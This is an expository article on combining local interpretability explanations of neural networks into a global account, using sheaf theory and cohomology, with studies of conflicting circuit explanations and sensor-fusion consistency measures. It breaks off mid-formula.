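# Combining local explanations of model behavior into a globally consistent account

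## Local explanations and what it means for them to fit together

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms people can understand, how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, does this with billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell how it works just by looking at them. Researchers therefore explain such models one piece at a time. For example, one team works out how a model adds two small numbers, while another finds an internal signal that rises whenever a text mentions a particular bridge. In *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, Wang (2026) calls this locality a striking feature of current methods, which explain particular data points, circuits or feature directions and never the model as a whole.

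A *local explanation* covers only some of a model's inputs, contexts or components. A *global account* is a single explanation that holds for all of them. Whether local explanations add up to a global account depends on whether they agree wherever they overlap, and whether explanations that agree can always be joined into one. Sheaf theory is the mathematical study of this passage from local to global. Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues (2025) survey its uses in computer science in *Sheaf theory*.

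### Four kinds of local explanation

A *probe* reads one property from a network's internal state. As the network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state h. A linear probe is a fixed direction v that turns this list into a single score, vᵀh. To build one for honesty, a researcher tells the model to answer honestly in some runs and dishonestly in others, records the hidden states, and fits v so that the score is high in the honest runs and low in the dishonest ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, but unlike a thermometer, a probe has only been shown to work on data similar to the data used to fit it.

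A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's components that carries out a particular task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its parts, such as the attention heads that move information between words, and whose edges are the direct causal paths between them. In a standard task the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and see whether the model still favors Mary over John. The degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes is its *faithfulness*, which Rai and colleagues score as

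(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, G is the full model, C the circuit on its own, and ∅ the model with the circuit switched off as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than nothing. The score is an average over a set of test sentences, so a high one vouches for the circuit on sentences of that type.

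Researchers use *features from a learned dictionary* to try to get around the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The autoencoder computes activations f = φ(Wh + b), where φ is a simple nonlinear function, and rebuilds h from f with a second set of weights. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the entries of f at zero. An automatic procedure then labels each entry by summarizing the inputs that activate it, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes. The best-known example is a feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge. Because the label summarizes only the texts used in this procedure, it may not describe what the feature does on other texts.

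A *per-input attribution* is the most local of the four. It gives each token (a word or fragment of a word) a score for its contribution to a single prediction. If a classifier rates the review "slow but beautiful" as positive, the attribution for that review might give "beautiful" a large positive score and "slow" a small negative one.

### Three kinds of conflict

The plainest conflict is between two explanations of the same inputs. Attribution methods supply plenty of cases, since *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that they tend to disagree even on one input and one model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks that found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that practitioners treat as interchangeable. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the words in the same order, and 0 that their orders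 have nothing to do with each other.)

Much of this disagreement is not contradiction. Two methods may use different baselines, or assumptions about what the input would be if a word were absent. They then measure different quantities, so their results need not agree. According to the same paper, a method is truly unstable when it yields different orderings on different runs with all of these settings fixed. What is being explained can also change while the method stays the same. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) applies one method to one model, prompt and generated text and gets different maps, depending on whether the words the model has already written are treated as inputs used in the explanation or as outputs to trace back to the prompt.

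Two explanations of the same input can also both be partly right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that solve a problem with several mechanisms at once. When a model adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism may determine whether the sum is even or odd while another determines its final digit, and both favor 95. A researcher who finds the parity mechanism and a researcher who finds the final-digit mechanism will publish different explanations of the same sum without either being mistaken.

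Another problem arises when a model uses different mechanisms on different inputs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier work on short lists had found that models look up the answer by position, returning the name from the second clause because "pie" is there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list to 20 clauses and ran pairs of prompts, transplanting the hidden state from one run into the other. They built the pairs so that each candidate mechanism predicted a different answer after the transplant. In the model they show in most detail, position controlled the answer at the two ends of the list but explained only about 20% of the behavior in the middle. There the model relied on a lexical mechanism (find the clause that contains "pie") and on what they call a reflexive one (follow a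 direct pointer to "Ann").

"The model retrieves by position" is therefore true of some inputs and false of others, and it contradicts "the model retrieves by content" only if someone applies one of them to the whole list. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit from one version of a task often fails on another. An account that also covers where each mechanism applies resolves the conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built such an account, a combined model of the three mechanisms that estimates the language model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

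The remaining conflict is the hardest to see because the explanations use different terms and so never explicitly contradict each other. One researcher might describe a behavior in terms of attention heads and another in terms of dictionary features, or both might use dictionaries that they trained separately. Without a translation between the two descriptions, nobody can tell whether they agree. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that nobody can objectively verify, compare or compose mechanistic explanations without a formal framework, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that one dictionary works for a layer in every context, but *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*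 (2026) reports that this assumption can fail.

### Patches, overlaps and gluing

Sheaf theory requires the researcher to write down where each explanation applies and how to translate between explanations, which these disputes tend to leave vague. A *patch* is the region of inputs, states or contexts on which a local explanation is supposed to hold, and the *overlap* of two patches is the part they share. In a seminar talk, *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, Wang (2026) collects every acceptable explanation of the model on each patch U into a set F(U). If a smaller patch V lies inside U, then an explanation on U gives one on V by dropping whatever concerns the rest of U. This rule is the *restriction map* from F(U) to F(V). Restricting in two steps must give the same result as restricting in one. An assignment of data to patches, together with such maps, is a *presheaf*.

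Two further properties turn a presheaf into a *sheaf*:

- *Separation*: if two global wholes have the same restriction to every patch, they are the same.
- *Gluing*: if the data on the patches agree on every overlap, some global whole restricts to all of them.

Separation and gluing can each fail, even with only three inputs, A, B and C. Suppose an explanation of a patch ranks its inputs, without ties, by how strongly the model responds to them, and restricting a ranking to a smaller patch removes the inputs outside that patch. If each patch contains one input, all six rankings of A, B and C restrict to the same ranking on every patch, so separation fails. If the patches are instead the pairs {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, separation holds, because the three pairwise orders determine the full ranking. But gluing fails if the local rankings put A above B, B above C, and C above A. These rankings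 agree on every overlap, because each overlap is a single input and has only one ranking, yet no ranking of all three inputs restricts to them.

Whether local explanations glue therefore depends on the model, on what counts as an explanation, and on how the patches divide the inputs. Tables that list the model's output for every input in a patch always glue, because they don't have to compress anything and any that agree on their overlaps merge into one larger table. That lack of compression is also why a table wouldn't count as an explanation. If an explanation must be simpler than the table, such as a ranking or a short program, the merged result may be too complex to qualify.

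In a sheaf, each choice of local data that agrees on all overlaps is called a *global section* and corresponds to exactly one global whole. Real explanations seldom agree exactly. Engineers who merge sensor readings use a number called the consistency radius to measure how far a set of local observations is from agreeing.

### Sheaves on a graph

For calculation it helps to replace sets of explanations by vectors. The standard reference is Hansen and Ghrist (2018), *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves*. A *cellular sheaf* on a graph has a vector space at each node, a vector space at each edge, and for each end of each edge a linear restriction map from the node's space to the edge's. One can think of a node as a patch, of the vectors at the node as the possible local data, and of the edge as the overlap of two patches, with a comparison space into which both sides translate their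 data. *Cellular Sheaves of Lattices and the Tarski Laplacian* (2020) makes the connection exact: a cellular sheaf is a discrete version of a sheaf on a space, with cells standing for the patches and their intersections. (A graph records only pairwise overlaps; three patches that all meet would call for a filled-in triangle.)

Ayzenberg and colleagues explain that on a finite structure such as a graph, every assignment of spaces and maps of this kind is a sheaf, because separation and gluing hold automatically. We therefore learn nothing about a neural network from the mere fact that someone has built a cellular sheaf from it. The informative parts are the choice of restriction maps and whether any data agree under those maps.

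Take three contexts, each of which holds one number. The numbers might be the readings of one probe in news articles, product reviews and dialogue. The rules for translating between contexts are

x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃, x₃ = −x₁.

In the sheaf, every restriction map is multiplication by 1, except the map from context 1 to the edge between contexts 3 and 1, which is multiplication by −1. The minus sign would mean that the same hidden-state direction stands for praise in dialogue and blame in news. *Sheaf Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same device to represent a negative link in a network.

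Nonzero numbers can satisfy any two of these rules: (1, 1, 1) satisfies the first and second, (1, 1, −1) the first and third, and (1, −1, −1) the second and third. All three rules together give x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −x₁, so every number must be zero. Ayzenberg and colleagues call this structure a Möbius sheaf, after the strip of paper with a half twist.

Three gears in a ring are a physical example of the same thing. Meshed gears must turn in opposite directions. Any two of the gears can do this, but a ring with an odd number of gears locks, as Ghrist and Ghrist (2026) point out in *Impossible by Degrees*. If the gears are the same size and x₁ is the clockwise speed of the first, x₂ the counterclockwise speed of the second, and x₃ the clockwise speed of the third, then the three points of contact impose exactly the three rules above, and the zero solution means that no gear turns.

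The zero solution always exists because linear maps send zero to zero. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (2026) therefore examines whether a *nonzero* global section exists. The same question is useful for explanations, because a probe that outputs zero everywhere is consistent across all contexts but provides no information.

The *coboundary* d is the operator that computes the disagreement on each edge. Give each edge a direction, take the data at its two ends, translate both into the edge's space and subtract. For the triangle this gives three numbers:

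- on the edge between 1 and 2: x₁ − x₂
- on the edge between 2 and 3: x₂ − x₃
- on the edge between 3 and 1: x₃ − (−x₁) = x₃ + x₁

The global sections are the data that d sends to zero. They form the kernel of d, which is called the zeroth cohomology, *H⁰*. In the triangle with the flipped sign, *H⁰* contains only the zero vector, so its dimension is 0. If the third rule were x₃ = x₁ instead, the last entry would be x₃ − x₁, the global sections would be the vectors (t, t, t), and *H⁰* would have dimension 1.

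The *sheaf Laplacian* L = dᵀd, where d is the coboundary, measures how inconsistent data are, not just whether they are consistent. For any data x, xᵀLx is the sum of the squared disagreements over all edges. It is zero exactly when every disagreement is zero, so the kernel of L is again H⁰. For the flipped triangle, L has the rows (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 4. The data (1, 1, 1) satisfy two rules and miss the third by 2, so their total squared disagreement is 4. Because the smallest eigenvalue is 1, the total squared disagreement is always at least x₁² + x₂² + x₃², so no nonzero data are close to consistent relative to their size.

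The Laplacian also gives a procedure for reaching agreement. Ayzenberg and colleagues describe *sheaf diffusion*, which repeatedly nudges the data in the direction that lowers the total disagreement. Starting from (3, 0, 0), the numbers settle at (1, 1, 1) under the rule x₃ = x₁ and all shrink to zero under x₃ = −x₁.

This type of disagreement score depends on the scale of the restriction maps. Rewriting the flipped rule as 10x₃ = −10x₁ leaves the solutions unchanged but raises the score of (1, 1, 1) from 4 to 400. Hansen and Ghrist treat such a factor as the degree of emphasis on discrepancies over an edge, and they also show that two different sheaves can have the same Laplacian. If both restriction maps on an edge are zero, any data count as being in perfect agreement over that edge.

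### What H¹ measures

The first cohomology, *H¹*, is the space of all edge data divided by the part that d can produce. A list with one number per edge can be read as the differences required between neighboring nodes, and only some of these lists come from data at the nodes. The dimension of *H¹* counts the independent ways in which the required differences can go unmet.

Suppose a judge compares three items and reports that A exceeds B by 1, B exceeds C by 1, and C exceeds A by 1. Scores for the three items would have to satisfy

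(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0,

because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The judge's numbers add up to 3. No scores can produce them, although any two of the three comparisons are perfectly compatible. This is the quantitative form of the circular ranking that defeated gluing above, and the sheaf behind it is the plain triangle, with the rule x₃ = x₁. The loop sum is the only test that a list of three comparisons has to pass there, so H¹ has dimension 1.

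*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses this observation to rank films and other goods. Its method finds the scores whose differences best fit the reported comparisons, by least squares, and uses the remaining error to measure how far to trust the ranking. For the circular judge, the best scores are a three-way tie, which accounts for none of the reported differences. If the judge had said instead that A exceeds C by 1, the loop sum would be 1. The best scores would then put A above B by 2/3 and B above C by 2/3, with an error of 1/3 on each comparison. The same arithmetic applies to the logarithms of exchange rates, where a nonzero loop sum means that a trader can profit by changing money in a circle.

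The flipped triangle has the contradictory rules, yet its H¹ is zero, so H¹ does not count contradictions. If we require a difference of 1 on each edge, the equations are x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₃ + x₁ = 1, and the solution is x₁ = 3/2, x₂ = 1/2 and x₃ = −1/2. Any other required differences also have a solution, because d has an inverse. The table shows this triangle beside the plain one and a third in which both restriction maps on the last edge are zero, so contexts 3 and 1 are not compared.

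| Third rule | Global sections | dim H⁰ | dim H¹ | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ = −x₁ | only (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| x₃ = x₁ | all (t, t, t) | 1 | 1 | 0, 3, 3 |
| none (zero maps) | all (t, t, t) | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 |

H¹ counts redundancy among the rules. In the plain triangle, the rule x₃ = x₁ already follows from the other two, and Ayzenberg and colleagues trace the H¹ of a cycle to this sort of dependency. A redundant rule adds nothing when the demanded differences are all zero, but otherwise it is one more condition that the demands may violate. The table's last two rows have the same dimensions for H⁰ and H¹, so these dimensions cannot distinguish a comparison that succeeded from one that never took place.

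On a graph, the dimension of H⁰ minus that of H¹ equals the total dimension of the node spaces minus that of the edge spaces. In the triangle, both totals are three, so H⁰ and H¹ always have the same dimension, and H¹ can be nonzero only if a nonzero global section exists. In a larger graph with many comparisons, a large H¹ mostly reflects the number of edges. For example, ten contexts with one number each and a one-dimensional comparison for every pair give 45 edges. H¹ then has dimension 36 if all the contexts agree under plain equality, and 35 if the comparison rules allow only zero.

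Filling in triangles changes the count again. If A, B and C form a solid two-dimensional cell, only edge data that sum to zero around the cell can contribute to H¹, so the circular judge's report no longer does. Jiang and colleagues class such a report as a local inconsistency. They reserve "harmonic" for comparisons that are consistent on every triangle but inconsistent around some longer loop, and their example is a cycle of six items.

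Much of the literature nevertheless describes H¹ as the obstruction to a global solution, which is correct because that literature uses a different H¹. Ghrist and Ghrist use it to explain the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid that looks possible at every corner but cannot exist. In their treatment of gears, each gear has state 0 or 1 for its direction of spin, and arithmetic is modulo 2. Each contact requires the states of the two touching gears to add up to 1. These required sums are now the edge data, and the gears can turn only if some choice of states produces them, which happens when the required sums around every loop add up to an even number. A loop of four gears can turn because its total is 4, but a loop of three locks because its total is 3.

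The same test works on the flipped triangle. If 0 stands for a rule that keeps the sign and 1 for a rule that reverses it, the loop sum is 0 + 0 + 1. This is odd, so the rules define a nonzero element of H¹ with coefficients modulo 2. Equivalently, a number carried once around the triangle comes back with its sign reversed, which is the simplest case of holonomy. The contradiction appears as a nonzero class in H¹ when the data are the signs, and as a zero H⁰ when the data are the numbers that must satisfy the rules.

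## Circuits for the same behavior that disagree

A tool for measuring disagreement is only useful if explanations of real networks disagree. This is hard to establish in a large model because nobody can list every circuit it contains. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks small enough to search almost completely. They then checked whether one mechanistic explanation or several passed the usual tests.

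### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network consists of an arrangement of simple logic gates (the algorithm) and a location for each gate among the neurons. Some researchers look for the location first and others start from the algorithm, so the team tried both.

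For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, deleting all other neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we set it between 1 and 2. An interpretation is *consistent* if computing each gate from the gates that feed it gives the same value as running the network and reading the neuron. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

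The algorithm-first strategy starts from candidate algorithms. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both", as "A without B, or B without A", or as dozens of other formulas. Méloux and colleagues took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that behave like their intermediate gates. The standard test sets a gate to the value it would have on a different input, makes the matching change to the neurons, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The share of cases in which they do is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The search found 159 ways of matching gates to groups of neurons with a perfect score of 1, including some for each algorithm.

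Together the two searches produced 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and all of them pass. In other small networks, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits in these larger experiments.

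Language models have to learn far more tasks than these networks, which might reduce the number of alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained one network to compute several gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but didn't change significantly after that. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these, joined to the untouched earlier layers, reproduces the whole network's behavior. However, each circuit leaves out very little of the network, so the result is weaker evidence about the small circuits that researchers usually look for.

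It is less clear how many of these explanations really conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they have the same goal and come from the same strategy but involve different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. All of them cover the same inputs, so dividing the inputs into patches would not separate them. Some of the differences probably come from redundancy. If a network contains two working copies of a gate, two circuits that each use one copy will differ without either being wrong, as with the parity and final-digit mechanisms for addition. The neuron that could be OR or AND is a harder case. Its activation carries both distinctions, and the two interpretations differ on which one the later neurons rely on. We can't distinguish these cases from a perfect score. Preferring small circuits doesn't resolve the question either, since in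 these experiments it failed to single out one explanation.

Uniqueness does not seem to matter for an explanation that stands alone, but the lack of it causes trouble for anyone who wants to join several. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an explanation that engineers can use to predict and control a network may be good enough even if a rival does equally well. When explanations must be joined, however, each patch may have thousands of acceptable ones. If two teams each pick one for neighboring patches, their choices may well fail to match on the overlap. They would learn little about the model from the mismatch, because another pair of equally good explanations might match.

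### Circuits in language models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for similar problems in five language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with two to four billion parameters each. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice task about colors named in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. They did this once with large components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers that process each word position separately), and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these components but more than 200,000 neurons.

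To find a circuit, they altered the prompt so that the right answer changed, and estimated how much each unit contributed to the change. They did this separately with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, and RelP, which passes relevance scores backward from layer to layer. The circuit Cᵢ for example i is the top 10% of units by estimated contribution. The task circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of the Cᵢ.

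A task circuit is *consistent* if it covers most of the circuit for each example. Li and Subramani measure this by

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

It is *specific* if switching it off harms its own task more than switching off the circuit of some other task would. For a task A, the specificity gap is

(drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit).

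A gap near zero means other tasks' circuits matter as much to A as its own. The table gives the median reuse and the specificity gap, with EAP-IG before the slash and RelP after it. The last column compares the two methods' circuits for the same task using the Jaccard index (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them).

| Units | Reuse | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | Overlap between methods |
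|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 | 0.23 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 | 0.16 |

Component circuits are consistent because mostly the same components matter in every task. In one of the Llama models, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG task circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. For most tasks, switching off the circuit did more harm than switching off a random set of components of the same size and composition. But a list of components that matter in every task explains little about how the model adds. Addition was the only task for which Li and Subramani found a clearly specific set of components. When they compared its circuit with those of other tasks and switched off only the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

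Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. They are specific to their task, but few neurons recur in at least half of the examples. This low reuse could reflect a conflict between explanations of different inputs, with separate sets of neurons for different sums, or it could reflect one diffuse mechanism that varies from example to example. Reuse can be low even when the circuits for any two examples overlap substantially. If each example used a random 40% of a common pool of neurons, any two circuits would share about 40% of their neurons, but no neuron would reach the 50% threshold, so reuse would be zero.

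In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with dictionary features from sparse autoencoders. The feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. An addition circuit made of components may therefore differ in specificity and consistency from one made of neurons or features.

The most direct evidence of disagreement is the Jaccard index of 0.23 between the two methods' circuits. This is well above the index of about 0.05 expected for two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components, but two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.23 share only about 37% of their components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56, which corresponds to sharing about 72%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Both methods explain the same behavior on the same inputs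 but estimate importance differently, so their disagreement may be like that between attribution methods with different baselines.

### How the test changes the circuit

Researchers could try to settle such disagreements by testing which circuit is more faithful. The test requires switching off the rest of the model, which they can do in several ways. *Zero ablation* replaces an activation with zero, *mean ablation* with its average over many prompts, and *resample ablation* with its value on another prompt. Researchers can also ablate whole components or only the connections between them, at every word position or only at some.

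*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varies these choices on the best-known circuit in the field, the one for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Under other reasonable settings, that figure ranges from below 0% (the circuit favors the wrong name) to above 100% (it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does).

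The faithfulness score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins for the right name are 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit's margin is 2 on both. Dividing the average margins gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit may be faithful on average without being faithful on many of the inputs it is supposed to explain.

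Two different circuits for the same behavior can each be right under a different test, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer (the type of network used in language models) that a compiler had built from a known program. For each character in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about the positions of the characters, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy from another text, so the circuit works without the connection. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth and concluded that three automatic search methods, which used resample ablation, had partly failed. All three methods scored perfectly when compared with the resample-ablation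 circuit.

The two circuits explain different things, since one includes the mechanism that keeps track of positions and the other takes positions as given. Researchers combining circuits should therefore record the ablation method as part of the claim about each circuit. Otherwise, harmless differences like this one will look like contradictions.

General claims about circuits can apparently hold across methods even when the individual circuits change. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The contrast they found between component and neuron circuits also holds for both attribution methods.

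### When two explanations are the same

How many explanations disagree, and which ones contradict each other, depends on the criterion we choose for when two explanations are the same. The algorithm-first search on the XOR network found 159 placements. These reduce to two algorithms if the location of a gate doesn't matter, and to a single explanation if only inputs and outputs matter, because both algorithms compute XOR.

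In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call any network that an interpretation correctly describes an *implementation* of it. They propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, they measure how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

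Two interpretations may share all, some, or none of their implementations. They are incompatible, in the sense of contradicting each other, only if they share none, because then no network could satisfy both. The explanations of the XOR network don't contradict each other, because that network implements all of them. Two of them may still differ in meaning, if some other network implements one and not the other. Méloux and colleagues therefore found many explanations that are distinct but, by the tests they used, true of the same network.

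Sun and Toneva also estimate whether two *networks* share an interpretation without working out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, judging similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 in that case and 0 if the same one is always closer.

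Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects partial similarity. On the Mary-and-John task, they compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family of open models, for which earlier studies had found a different circuit. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher, and Sun and Toneva could not determine why.

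The criterion still leaves important choices to the researcher. One is the level of detail. If an interpretation is the full circuit and can be matched to a network in only one way, that circuit is its only implementation. If an interpretation records only inputs and outputs and any matching is allowed, every network with the right behavior implements it. Equivalence is informative only between these extremes. Another choice is which parts of a network to treat as irrelevant when making variants. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took these parts from earlier circuit studies, whose judgments of relevance depend on the ablation method, as we have just seen. The score is therefore not a fully independent check on those circuits.

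### Structure that is unique

Perhaps researchers have been looking for uniqueness in the wrong object. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, accept that circuits and learned dictionaries vary with the method, but prove that a different description of the model does not. They follow the hidden state x at one word position as it passes from layer to layer, and treat whatever attention brings in from other positions as an outside input u. They choose a list of N functions of the state, Ψ(x), and fit matrices A and B such that

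Ψ(next state) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu.

The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which certain combinations of these functions grow, shrink or rotate in one layer. Rewriting the functions in other coordinates changes A but not its eigenvalues. Under the theorem's assumptions, anyone who estimates the eigenvalues from M samples will get the same values, apart from their order, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

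The eigenvalue is unique once we have chosen the functions, but the theorem doesn't make two researchers choose the same ones. Suppose a layer halves its input x. With the function Ψ(x) = x, the eigenvalue is 1/2, and it stays 1/2 if we measure 10x instead. With Ψ(x) = x², it is 1/4, because (x/2)² = x²/4. With a constant function, it is 1 whatever the network does. Researchers who choose different functions will therefore still have explanations in different terms.

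The proof also assumes that the chosen functions are closed under the layer, which means that applying a function to the next state always gives some combination of the functions applied to the current one. If the layer sent x to x/2 + x², then x alone would not meet this condition, and the best-fitting A would depend on which inputs we sampled. Dhor and Chen measured how far real models are from this condition. With their own choice of 32 functions, the relative error of the fit was 30% for GPT-2, 18% for a Gemma model and 15% for a Qwen model. More data does not remove the resulting bias. Constant functions would satisfy the condition but, like the probe that always outputs zero, would be uninformative.

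Another assumption is that the outside input is uncorrelated with the state. In a transformer, attention computes this input partly from the state itself. Most of the input was not predictable from the state, but the strongest correlation between a combination of input components and a combination of state components was between 0.82 and 0.96 in the three models. When Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part of the input before fitting, the eigenvalues changed by five to nine times the difference between fits on two halves of the data. Keeping or removing that part is defensible, so the supposedly unique answer depends on this choice even when the functions are fixed.

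Of the three models, only the Qwen model showed the predicted rate of convergence, with the error shrinking roughly as 1/√M. At that rate, a hundred times as much data would make the error ten times smaller. At the rate Dhor and Chen observed in GPT-2, it would make the error less than four times smaller. The theorem also requires the eigenvalues to be well separated, but this matters less, because Dhor and Chen prove a weaker version without that requirement.

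A set of eigenvalues also doesn't explain how a model performs a task. To get something like a circuit, Dhor and Chen selected the 16 directions in GPT-2 that contributed most to the Mary-and-John task, each belonging to an eigenvalue. When they repeated the selection on fresh samples of data, the median agreement was only 0.29, where 1 means identical. Removing the top eight directions cut the model's preference for the right name by 25%, while removing the eight directions in which its states vary most cut it by 60%. The eigenvalues also failed as a test of whether two models are alike. With sampling error as the threshold, the test classified all nine pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights as distinct.

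In another experiment, Dhor and Chen added a penalty to the training of sparse autoencoders to bring their features closer to the closure condition. At the best setting, the eigenvalues differed 41% less between two halves of the data, but the average similarity between features from different training runs fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Researchers who trained their autoencoders this way would therefore agree less on the features they use to explain the model.

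## Sensor fusion, where the consistency tools come from

A yes-or-no test for a global section does not distinguish between explanations of one network that differ slightly and ones that differ completely. Engineers who combine readings from several instruments, which is called *sensor fusion*, have the same problem because real readings almost never agree exactly. The mathematician Michael Robinson developed a way to measure how far the readings are from agreeing. *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration* (Robinson, 2016) illustrates this method with a simulated search for a crashed airliner. Other researchers have adapted it to statistical models, and Robinson and two coauthors have proposed using it on texts.

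### Modeling the sensors before any data arrive

The search has five sources of information. The flight plan gives the plane's last known position, and air traffic control radar gives its position and velocity. Two amateur radio operators each record the time of an emergency signal and the compass direction it came from. A satellite image shows a possible crash site. A field office collects all this and keeps its own estimates of the plane's last position, its velocity, and the time of the crash.

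Robinson first writes down which quantities each source reports. Sources overlap where they report the same quantity. For example, the two radio operators both report the time of the signal.

The next step is to choose the restriction maps, which translate one source's data into terms that another source can check. Some of them just drop information. To compare the radar with the flight plan, for example, we leave out the velocity. Others need some geometry. If the plane was last seen at (x, y) with velocity (vₓ, v_y) and crashed a time t later, the field office's estimates put the crash at

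(x + vₓt, y + v_yt),

which we can compare with the site in the satellite image. The direction from a radio operator to this point should also match the direction that the operator recorded.

At this stage the sheaf only specifies what would count as agreement. It contains no readings, so nobody can adjust the comparisons to suit the data.

The readings come in as an *assignment* a, which gives every patch U a value a(U) whether or not the values agree. The *consistency radius* of the assignment is its largest disagreement:

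c(a) = the maximum, over all patches U and all smaller patches V inside them, of the distance between a(V) and the restriction of a(U) to V.

The last step is fusion, which replaces the assignment a with the nearest global section s. Robinson measures the distance D(a, s) between them as the largest change to any single value.

### How much fusion must change the data

Robinson proves that for every global section s,

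D(a, s) ≥ c(a) / (1 + K),

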